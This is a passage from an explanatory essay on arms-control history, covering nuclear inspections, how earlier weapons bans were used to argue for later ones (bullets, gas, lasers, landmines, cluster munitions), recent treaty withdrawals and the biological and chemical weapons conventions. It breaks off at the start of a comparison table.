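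Iraq exploited these limits. It joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists tried to enrich uranium for weapons in buildings the inspectors did not visit, some of them on the same site. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections. By then, Coe and Vaynman note, Iraq had come very close to having nuclear weapons. Years of checking declared material had not prepared the agency to look for undeclared activities, and its clean reports may have made other governments less suspicious.

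The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloth and test the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, a method they used in Iraq after the war. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not accepted it by 2025.

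A failure of inspection prompted the protocol, though experience also contributed to it. Governments had known for two decades that inspectors saw only declared sites, but they tightened the rules only after a member had nearly built a bomb. They could do so within six years because the agency already had trained staff, laboratories and an agreement with almost every country concerned. The protocol adds to those agreements and leaves most of their provisions in place.

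Iraq is also the clearest case of inspections creating lasting distrust. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not question its staff without learning how to reach him. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he still had banned weapons. He no longer had any, but the United States invaded in 2003.

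McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, concludes that inspections should be intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but should not become a way of collecting intelligence. Governments that have seen inspectors' information misused may doubt that inspections will stay within that limit. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, after Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the agency inspected. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks, which it denied.

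### After the inspections stopped

American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 visits under New START before the two governments halted them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the visits never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own teams from working on equal terms. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty's exchanges of information, and the United States then withheld its own data. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists Russia's suspension among several setbacks for arms control. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

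The skills have partly outlasted the treaty. The American inspection agency became part of the larger Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998, and the treaty's detailed procedures are public. Inspectors from both countries have also resumed work after a break before, without much difficulty, when New START visits began in April 2011, sixteen months after START I ended. By the time New START expired, however, nobody had inspected a missile under it for nearly six years. Experienced inspectors retire or move to other jobs, and new ones can practise only on their own country's bases.

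The IAEA is better able to preserve its inspectors' skills because it works in many countries at once. If one country shuts inspectors out, they can keep working elsewhere. American and Russian inspectors had only each other's missiles to inspect, so a single political break ended the work of both.

A separate 1988 agreement, which requires the two countries to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, survived the suspension. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to give notice. The two countries can also still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, as they did under the SALT agreements of the 1970s. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so a new limit on deployed warheads would again require each side to let the other's inspectors in.

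## How one weapons ban is used to argue for the next

Once states have condemned one weapon, campaigners against another can argue that it is just as bad. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, called this grafting, as when a gardener joins a cutting to an established plant. He described it as a "mix of genealogical heritage and conscious manipulation". Campaigners inherit a tradition of bans but choose which parts of it to bring up.

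### How grafting works

An existing ban gives campaigners a principle they can apply to any other weapon that injures people. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Watts quotes their reason, a general objection to arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Since governments had already accepted that needless suffering was wrong, opponents of a later weapon only had to show that the weapon caused it. This is still difficult, because states have never agreed on exactly what the principle forbids. Some experts at a 1974 conference objected to the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because they thought all suffering in war was unnecessary.

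Campaigners also need a comparison, especially if the new weapon has no victims yet, because people can imagine the harm from a weapon they already fear more easily than the harm from one nobody has used. Opponents of a ban can make comparisons too. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that people had always called new weapons barbarous and adopted them anyway. He compared gas to the torpedo, which every navy accepted even though it could drown hundreds of sailors in a night.

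A good comparison threatens a government's reputation. If the government signed the earlier ban, it looks inconsistent when it defends a weapon that the public considers equally cruel. Suppose an army values a weapon at 4 units, and criticism at home and abroad for keeping it would do the government 3 units of harm. The government keeps the weapon. If campaigners persuade the public that the weapon resembles poison gas, and the harm rises to 6, the government gives it up. A government that values the weapon at 50 keeps it in both cases. Grafting can therefore decide whether a government gives up a weapon of moderate value, but it is unlikely to produce nearly enough criticism to make a government give up an essential one.

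### Judging an early rule twice

Percy and Renic (2025), in *A matter of time*, examined three attempts to regulate a weapon before armies had used it widely: explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. They argue that historians should judge such a rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by what later negotiators built from it. A rule that fails to control one weapon may still help negotiators write the next rule.

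They expect this because lawyers and diplomats who face a new weapon look for existing law to copy. An early rule on one weapon therefore makes states more likely to regulate similar ones. They also think states rarely stop regulating a weapon once they have started, although they may change the rule.

Percy and Renic accept much of the selection objection. They quote Morton Royse, who wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". They agree that a ban is easiest when a weapon seems to offer little military benefit and to do great moral harm. But they add that a weapon's military promise can sometimes help a ban, because a state that expects its rivals to benefit most from the weapon has a selfish reason to support the ban.

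Judging a rule twice is weak because the second judgement has no deadline, and historians who wait enough decades can find a later rule that resembles almost any earlier one. Percy and Renic also have no comparison group of weapons that states at first left unregulated. Their argument therefore depends on whether later negotiators actually used the earlier rule, and their three cases differ a good deal on this.

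### From explosive bullets to expanding ones

Explosive bullets were first designed to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867, one version also exploded on contact with something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government offered to give them up if other states did the same, and 19 states, nearly all European, agreed in 1868. Percy and Renic suggest that Russia may have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullets widely. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, insisted that the ban apply only to wars between the signatories. It could still use explosive bullets in its colonies.

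In the 1890s British soldiers found that their new Lee–Enfield rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. An ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded inside the body and did far more damage. In 1898 critics in Parliament suggested that these bullets broke international law. An 1868 declaration had banned exploding bullets. The government correctly answered that the Dum Dum bullets did not explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that they violated the spirit of the declaration.

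The bullets came up again at The Hague in 1899. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, argued that the army needed them for colonial wars, where, he claimed, "savage" enemies kept charging after several hits. The president of the commission considering the bullets replied that the wording of the proposed ban was close to what Britain had approved at St Petersburg. The conference adopted the ban over British and American objections, and Britain accepted it in 1907.

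This is good evidence of grafting, because participants used the earlier ban as an argument against a government that had signed it. Grafting isn't the only explanation, though. Other delegations supported the 1899 ban partly because they expected it to affect mainly Britain, so they gave up little themselves. Britain gave up something its army wanted, which Percy and Renic attribute to concern for its reputation. But it lost less than Ardagh had suggested, because in 1910 the British army adopted a pointed bullet that tended to tumble inside the body, causing severe wounds without expanding.

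Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that many colonial powers claimed the ban covered only wars among European nations, and she considers it fragile because it lacked enforcement. But over the longer term armies have mostly kept to it, even though, as Duck of Minerva observes, police forces and hunters still use expanding bullets, which suggests the bullets are useful. American military lawyers still check every new bullet against the law before the armed forces adopt it.

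Percy and Renic trace the 1980 ban on glass fragments to the same principle. If they are right, a ban on a moderately useful bullet led, more than a century later, to a ban on a weapon that hardly any army wanted. Grafting can produce a long series of bans in which the later ones require no greater sacrifice than the earlier ones.

### Bombing from the air

Delegates in 1899 limited the ban on dropping explosives from balloons to five years because they expected more accurate airships to appear soon. When renewal came up in 1907, several governments had changed sides. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban, and Lord Wolseley, one of its senior soldiers, had hoped that bombing from balloons would make up for its lack of troops. By 1907 Britain supported renewal because it feared that effective bombing from aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The same prospect led France, Germany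 and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, to oppose renewal.

The balloon ban lapsed for most major powers, but the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to the ban on bombarding undefended towns, so that it also covered attacks from the air. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

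A commission of jurists tried again in 1923. Its draft, known as the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted it. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but other delegations worried that countries could use civil aircraft in their place. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban.

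Percy and Renic still see value in the early rules. France justified its first large-scale air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying they made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law in a case about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

These examples show that officials knew of the rules and sometimes felt obliged to respond to them. But states that pledged at the start of the Second World War not to attack civilians from the air soon abandoned that restraint. The early drafts may have made the 1977 rules easier to write, but by then governments had seen what bombing does to cities and might have written similar rules without the 1899 precedent.

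### Gas shells and the Geneva Protocol

At the same conference in 1899, states banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and Mahan argued against the ban because nobody could show that an untried weapon was inhumane. After Germany's canister attack at Ypres, both sides fired gas shells in large numbers.

Price argued that the rule nevertheless survived because states had already set gas apart from other weapons in law. Each side accused the other of breaking the law, and German officials defended themselves by citing the ban's wording. High explosive and machine guns killed far more people, but there was no similar argument about whether armies could use them at all.

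The treaties that followed provide firmer evidence. When the victors forbade Germany to make gas in the Versailles Treaty of 1919, they described its use as already "prohibited". Negotiators reused much of this language in a 1922 treaty on submarines and gas, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. Delegates to a 1925 conference on the arms trade used the language again in the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war. They wrote in its preamble that most of the world's powers had already prohibited gas by treaty.

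The 1899 ban covered only projectiles, while the 1925 Geneva Protocol covers gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". During the Vietnam War, the United States argued that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Most members of the UN General Assembly disagreed in a 1969 vote, and in 1975 the United States gave up most wartime uses of both. Campaigners can extend a broadly worded rule to new weapons without negotiating another treaty.

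Trabucco gives more weight to the war itself, which made the public remember gas and showed that the existing law was inadequate. Gas blinded and choked soldiers, and this would probably have led to demands for a ban even if states had done nothing in 1899. The flamethrower, a rough comparison, also spread during the First World War and caused terrible injuries, but no earlier treaty had singled it out, and states adopted no general limits on incendiary weapons until 1980. This fits Price's account, although flamethrowers were used against far fewer soldiers than gas was.

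### Blinding lasers

The campaign against blinding lasers began on principle, before the weapons had any victims. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and then took the idea to the UN General Assembly. Most governments showed little interest because they thought the weapon was science fiction. A ban would have required them to give up almost nothing at that point, but they saw no reason to spend time on one. In an earlier article for the ICRC (2019), Renic argued that the campaign succeeded only once lasers began to look usable on the battlefield.

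Campaigners for a ban on blinding lasers compared them to poison gas. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet whose title paired gas in 1918 with lasers in the 1990s, reminding readers of the soldiers whom gas had blinded. Experts argued that blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering because doctors could not treat the injury and it did severe psychological damage. They also pointed out that many states still executed criminals but none blinded them.

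In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two lasers that could be used against people, which made the danger harder to dismiss. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind had joined the campaign. Shortly before the next round of talks, the US Department of Defense dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme. In October states adopted a ban on blinding lasers as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had ratified it, compared with 120 for the protocol on glass fragments.

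Critics reply that the protocol forbade almost nothing that armies wanted, because it does not cover lasers that blind by accident. The Pentagon had insisted on that exception. One reader commenting on the Duck of Minerva article asked what state would refuse to sign such a text, and another wrote that the Pentagon had drafted it. Both comments are unverified, but they are consistent with the protocol's wording and with Crootof's reading of it. Percy and Renic also attribute the ban partly to a shared view that blinding lasers had limited military use.

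The Pentagon's cancelled programme is evidence that the campaign had some effect. But as with the IMF's Article VIII, most of the change came before the state signed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the decision that made the treaty acceptable. The programme may have ended because of public pressure, because the weapon was disappointing, or both.

The same Vienna conference is also a test of whether success with an easy case helps with a harder one. Delegates agreed to ban blinding lasers but could not agree on tighter rules for landmines, and had to resume the landmine talks the following year. They had the same chairs, procedures and principles for both weapons. The obvious difference is that many armies relied on mines.

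### Mines and cluster munitions

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines used the same method on a weapon that armies valued more. It relied on the principle that soldiers must distinguish between other soldiers and civilians, which a buried mine cannot do. Campaigners could compare mines to poison gas, which also harms whoever comes into contact with it. Unlike the campaigners against lasers, they could also point to victims, and they made sure that diplomats met them.

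Campaigners worked to lower estimates of mines' military value as well as to increase the shame of using them. A retired British officer commissioned by the Red Cross to review 26 conflicts found little evidence that mines had made much military difference. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* argues that negotiating humanitarian limits on a weapon can itself reduce the value governments see in it. If so, a campaign can make a ban seem like a smaller sacrifice to governments before they sign it.

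The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, and 122 countries signed within two days (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined, although all four had held large stocks of mines. The ban covers only mines set off by a person's presence or contact, so members could keep anti-vehicle mines and explosive charges that a soldier fires by remote control.

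The campaign against cluster munitions followed about a decade later. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which fail to explode on impact. Like mines, these can later kill people who step on them or pick them up. MAG says the mine treaty inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The connection between the mine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty is the best evidence of carry-over in this series. Many of the same organisations and governments worked on both, and both times they moved negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons when talks there stalled. They also copied the mine treaty's text. Members of both treaties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, make it, store it, transfer it or help anyone else to do so. The mine treaty's negotiators had taken much of this language from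 the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties also set deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land, and require help for survivors.

The 2006 war in Lebanon, in which Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into the south of the country, also helps explain why governments wanted a treaty at that moment. But they were able to write one in less than two years, outside the UN's usual forum and without the largest military powers, because they had learned how to do so in Ottawa.

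Members gave up real weapons under the cluster treaty. *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, by Davis, Brockmann and colleagues, reports that members finished destroying all their stocks in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty. But negotiators had again reduced what members had to give up, by exempting certain advanced munitions that some European armies had already bought. These contain fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect a single target.

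Countries outside the treaty have continued to use cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Human Rights Watch also recorded use by Iran, Myanmar and Thailand between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and it counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025.

### Nuclear weapons

Supporters of nuclear disarmament consciously modelled their campaign on the one against landmines. They shifted the debate from deterrence and national security to what a nuclear explosion does to people, a change that Project Ploughshares considers essential to their success. They argued that states had already banned chemical and biological weapons by treaty, leaving nuclear weapons as the only weapons of mass destruction without a comprehensive ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons,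 whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, possess or use them.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO member. The table compares the three treaties by how the main holders of each weapon responded when campaigners asked them to give it up.

| Treaty | Holders that joined | Holders that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Ukraine and others | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States and others |
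| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others | China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, the United States and others |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | None | Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States |

Britain and France are the clearest example of this pattern. They accepted the principle and gave up mines and then cluster munitions, but this did not make them willing to give up nuclear weapons. Trabucco concludes from other cases that attempts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The large powers that stayed out of the mine treaty also stayed out of the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties, so campaigners were mostly persuading the same governments each time.

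Defenders of the nuclear treaty hope it will strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons and put pressure on governments that have them, though they do not expect it to disarm anyone immediately. Krepon doubted this while the treaty was still in preparation, writing in Arms Control Wonk that a norm could not take hold unless at least some nuclear states took part, and that supporters had explained their aims much better than how they would achieve them. He compared the proposal to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a renunciation of war that Japan ignored three years later. He also feared that the treaty would compete with the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty and damage both.

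The nuclear states have so far not responded as the treaty's supporters hoped. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that they still resist disarmament commitments and are spending more on their arsenals. They also boycotted the 2017 negotiations, whereas the main military powers of 1925 took part in writing the Geneva Protocol, even though some ratified it late. Supporters can therefore take less encouragement from the fact that the protocol also looked weak for decades.

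### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, no state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty before. Lithuania's government said it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which was using cluster munitions in Ukraine.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. (SIPRI lists Finland as the last to leave, but Global Rift and MAG both list Poland.) Lithuania has also left the cluster treaty, which the other four never joined.

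Some of the states withdrawing from the mine ban treaty are already preparing to acquire mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* summarises the mine campaign's annual report, which describes a Polish plan to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers. Production could begin as early as the end of 2026. Finland is also preparing to bring mines back into its arsenal.

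Ukraine cannot leave in the same way. Under the mine treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore says it has suspended the treaty. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has made and used new mines, including some it 3D-prints and drops from drones, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

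The negotiators wrote the wartime rule to stop members from leaving when they most wanted to use mines. The rule has kept Ukraine in the treaty but has not prevented it from using mines. Ukraine's neighbours left while still at peace, perhaps partly because they saw that they would be unable to leave during a war.

In terms of the earlier example, Russia's invasion raised the value of mines for these countries from 4 to far above it, but the shame attached to mines did not rise. In all five countries, a serious fear of invasion outweighed 28 years of governments condemning the weapon. Percy and Renic's observation that states rarely deregulate a weapon may therefore describe periods when few members had a strong reason to do so.

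Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called the withdrawals and new production "dangerous steps backward" but said that they "do not define the treaty". She pointed to Lebanon, which joined in 2026 in the middle of a conflict. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before, and the treaty still has about 162 members. Of the three new members, Lebanon is the strongest evidence of continued support, because a country at risk of attack has more to lose by giving up mines than a Pacific island does.

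Others point to the harm mines do. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to "recommit" to ending the use and production of mines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). These replies restate the humanitarian case, which the five governments did not dispute, and do less to answer the claim that mines would help a small army delay an invasion.

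The cluster treaty's members met in Laos in September 2026 and adopted a five-year plan. Timor-Leste signed a declaration that it intends to join, as VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports. No other member has followed Lithuania in leaving the treaty. But few of the remaining members border Russia, and none has since fought a war on the scale of Ukraine's, so most have had little reason to leave.

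One exit from a treaty could also encourage another. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit from the cluster treaty took effect, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. Percy and Renic acknowledge that rules can unravel one after another, and give nuclear arms control as an example. Lithuania may have made the later exits easier by showing that a European democracy could leave such a treaty and face little more than criticism. But Russia's invasion is enough to explain all the exits, and their order is no better evidence of carry-over than the order of the bans.

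## Biological weapons first, chemical weapons second

In the late 1960s, governments publicly debated whether to ban biological weapons, the easier ban, before chemical weapons. Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, to cause disease. Chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve agents, poison people directly. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both in war but let states make and store them. Several delegations predicted how banning biological weapons alone would affect the chances of a chemical ban, and later events roughly test those predictions.

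### Britain's proposal to divide the subject

Britain suggested in July 1968 that negotiators in Geneva should deal with biological weapons separately. SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) reproduces the working paper that the British delegation submitted a few weeks later. It proposed a ban on making and possessing biological weapons as well as using them. Britain saw no prospect of this for chemical weapons, because some states regarded them as "a weapon they must be prepared to use". Armies had used them on a large scale before, and governments disagreed about whether a ban should cover tear gas. Biological weapons were more widely abhorred, and Britain argued that nobody had established their use in war. (Historians have since documented Japanese attacks with plague in China.)

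Britain admitted in its paper that inspectors could not verify a ban on either weapon. Hospitals and vets need many of the organisms that can be used as weapons, and an ordinary laboratory can grow them quickly and cheaply. The British delegate thought that any thorough inspection system would be too intrusive for governments to accept and would still miss violations. Britain therefore proposed only that UN experts might investigate complaints, and thought the alternative was "doing nothing at all".

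British ministers presented a separate ban on biological weapons as a route to the harder ban on chemical weapons. When they published a draft treaty in July 1969, they called it "a significant step towards the complete elimination" of both kinds of warfare, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Hansard also records that a minister assured the House of Lords that countries accepting the draft would undertake to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

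### What the weapons were worth to the United States

American officials assessed the value of both kinds of weapon before they agreed to give up either. In October 1969 National Security Council staff, summarising a review for President Richard Nixon's advisers, reported that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable, hard to control and so slow to take effect that a counterattack with them would come too late to matter. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably add nothing. Weapons meant to sicken people without killing them seemed useful only for a first strike on a poorly equipped enemy. The stocks also decayed, so the army had to replace 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, every year at a cost of $800,000.

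Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full biological arsenal. The agencies were much less willing to give up chemical weapons. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials believed that the Soviet Union was better equipped for chemical war in Europe. If Soviet troops attacked with gas, retaliating with gas would force them to fight in the same masks and heavy suits as the Americans. Critics inside the government argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter such an attack, but the Defense Department recommended keeping the ability to retaliate in kind.

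In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence, and kept the chemical stockpile for retaliation. Military value was one concern, but the National Security Archive describes an administration anxious to answer public criticism of its weapons programmes, which the Vietnam War had intensified. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies of biological weapons' high risk and limited use. The United States had another reason to want a general ban. National Security Council staff noted that the weapons were relatively inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could make them. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads has little to gain from a weapon of mass killing that poorer rivals could copy.

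The United States changed its view of inspection along with its view of the weapons. According to a paper in the Meselson Archive, it had earlier wanted to delay drafting until a working group had studied verification. By 1970 the American delegate in Geneva considered inspection unnecessary. In SIPRI's summary, he argued that biological weapons neither deterred an attack nor corrected a military imbalance, so a state could safely give up its own even if it knew a rival had kept them.

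### The fear of indefinite postponement

Opponents of the split thought governments should deal with chemical weapons first, if anything, because armies had actually used them, with terrible effect. In their view, a separate biological treaty might even seem to legitimise the chemical arms race. The French representative at the UN feared that any solution for chemical weapons "would be postponed indefinitely". According to Guthrie's working draft *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007), the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, made the same objection in July 1969. Other delegations cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its members had promised to seek an end to all tests, yet underground testing continued.

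Two countries suggested ways of banning biological weapons immediately while keeping up the pressure for a chemical ban. Morocco proposed a single treaty covering both weapons, with the chemical part taking effect after governments agreed on how to verify it, which they would have a set period to do. Nepal proposed pairing a biological ban with a moratorium on chemical weapons. Twelve non-aligned countries declared in August 1970 that the two subjects should stay together, but the Soviet Union and the United States each read the declaration as support for its own position.

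Jozef Goldblat, who wrote the SIPRI volume, thought the number of treaties would not matter if states were confident that the whole range of weapons would soon be banned. Many lacked that confidence. The Soviet government nevertheless changed its position in March 1971 and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and the United States soon agreed on a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

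### The 1972 convention

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. The drafters defined the ban by purpose because a list of banned organisms would have obstructed medicine and soon gone out of date. Members had nine months after the convention took effect in 1975 to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

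The convention created no inspectorate or permanent organisation, and it does not require members to declare what they once held. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Britain's 1969 draft was stronger in one respect. A clause that Guthrie reproduces would have let a victim of biological attack complain directly to the UN Secretary-General.

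The promise about chemical weapons, by contrast, became stronger during the negotiations. The British draft committed members only to seek tighter constraints on the use of chemical weapons. Article IX of the final text commits them to continue negotiations in good faith "with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and on destroying them. Countries that feared postponement could cite this legal obligation, although it had no deadline. France criticised the convention for its lack of verification and did not join until 1984.

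### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records, and it broke the convention from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed biological weapons. Its institutes worked with military laboratories on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Peaceful research was good cover because the same fermentation tanks can produce vaccines or weapons.

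In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation in the Security Council. Ford notes that by 1984 the United States was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme but could not prove it to sceptics.

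Most of the proof came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before Britain and the United States had gained access to Russia's military laboratories. In its compliance report for 2005, the United States still judged that Russia had an offensive programme. In the 2020 edition, it said it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted everything left over from the Soviet period.

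Complying with the ban was therefore a small sacrifice for the United States but not for the Soviet Union. American officials had concluded from their own analysis that biological weapons were of little use, which was partly why they were willing to do without inspections. Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more. The treaty's other members couldn't tell from the signatures that the two countries valued the weapons differently.

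The biological ban also had limited value as preparation for a chemical one because it had no inspectors. Nobody learned under the convention how to inspect a laboratory or handle a disputed visit. American officials mostly learned from the Soviet violations that they should demand inspection the next time.

### Why a chemical ban took another twenty years

Negotiations on chemical weapons continued after 1972 but made little progress. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, supported a treaty that would ban the production and transfer of chemical weapons but leave existing stocks alone. Soviet and American officials held private talks from 1976 to 1980 without agreeing on inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed a complete ban under which inspectors could visit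 suspicious sites at short notice, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal as spying.

The Soviet position changed in August 1987, when Shevardnadze accepted mandatory inspections on demand. This change fits the timing of progress in the talks better than any other single cause, because they had been stuck on inspection for years and advanced quickly afterwards. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and inspect them. The Soviet government was also opening missile bases under the INF treaty, probably for much the same political reasons.

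Soviet acceptance was not enough while the United States wanted to keep some chemical weapons for retaliation. As late as 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed holding back 2 per cent of the stock until every country capable of making the weapons had joined. In May 1991 he dropped this condition and renounced chemical retaliation, effective when a treaty came into force. By then the weapons had lost most of their value to the United States. Congress had ordered the destruction of the ageing stockpile in 1985, although it also allowed production of a new type of shell. In 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, and the United States removed its chemical shells from West Germany. In 1969 the National Security Council had argued for keeping chemical weapons in case of a Soviet gas attack in Europe, but by 1991 the Warsaw Pact was dissolving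 and Soviet troops were leaving.

The Iran-Iraq war made a ban more urgent. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. UN investigators repeatedly confirmed the use of gas against Iran, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to condemn chemical weapons and call for a treaty. But the war also showed that gas could work against badly protected soldiers, which may have made the weapons more attractive to some governments. Several Arab states linked chemical disarmament to the issue of Israel's nuclear weapons. The war therefore better explains why the talks received attention than why the largest holders were willing to disarm.

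Chemical companies helped make the treaty practical. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western firms, which embarrassed the industry and led governments to tighten export controls. The companies earned little or nothing from weapons, and a treaty was likely to protect their reputation and their trade. In the late 1980s some of them let governments carry out trial inspections at their plants, so negotiators could see how to check production without exposing trade secrets. Companies also had reason to want their own governments to join, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, as in the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997.

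Article IX probably mattered least to the final decision, because it had been in force for more than a decade without producing a treaty, but it kept the subject on the agenda and gave other governments a promise to cite. The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention also shows the influence of the 1972 treaty. Its preamble refers to Article IX, and its definition of a chemical weapon uses the same test of purpose, types and quantities. Reusing that test saved the negotiators some difficult drafting, but the biological treaty offered no model for the inspection system, which took up most of their time.

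More than twenty years passed between the two treaties, so the French warning about delay was largely correct. But the separate biological ban may not have caused the delay. The United States had decided in 1969 to keep its chemical weapons, and a joint treaty in 1972 would have required it to reverse that decision at a time when neither superpower would accept inspections at home. If Britain had insisted on a joint treaty, there would probably have been no treaty on either weapon for some years.

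### Inspection under the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It has 193 members. The table compares it with the biological treaty.

| | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
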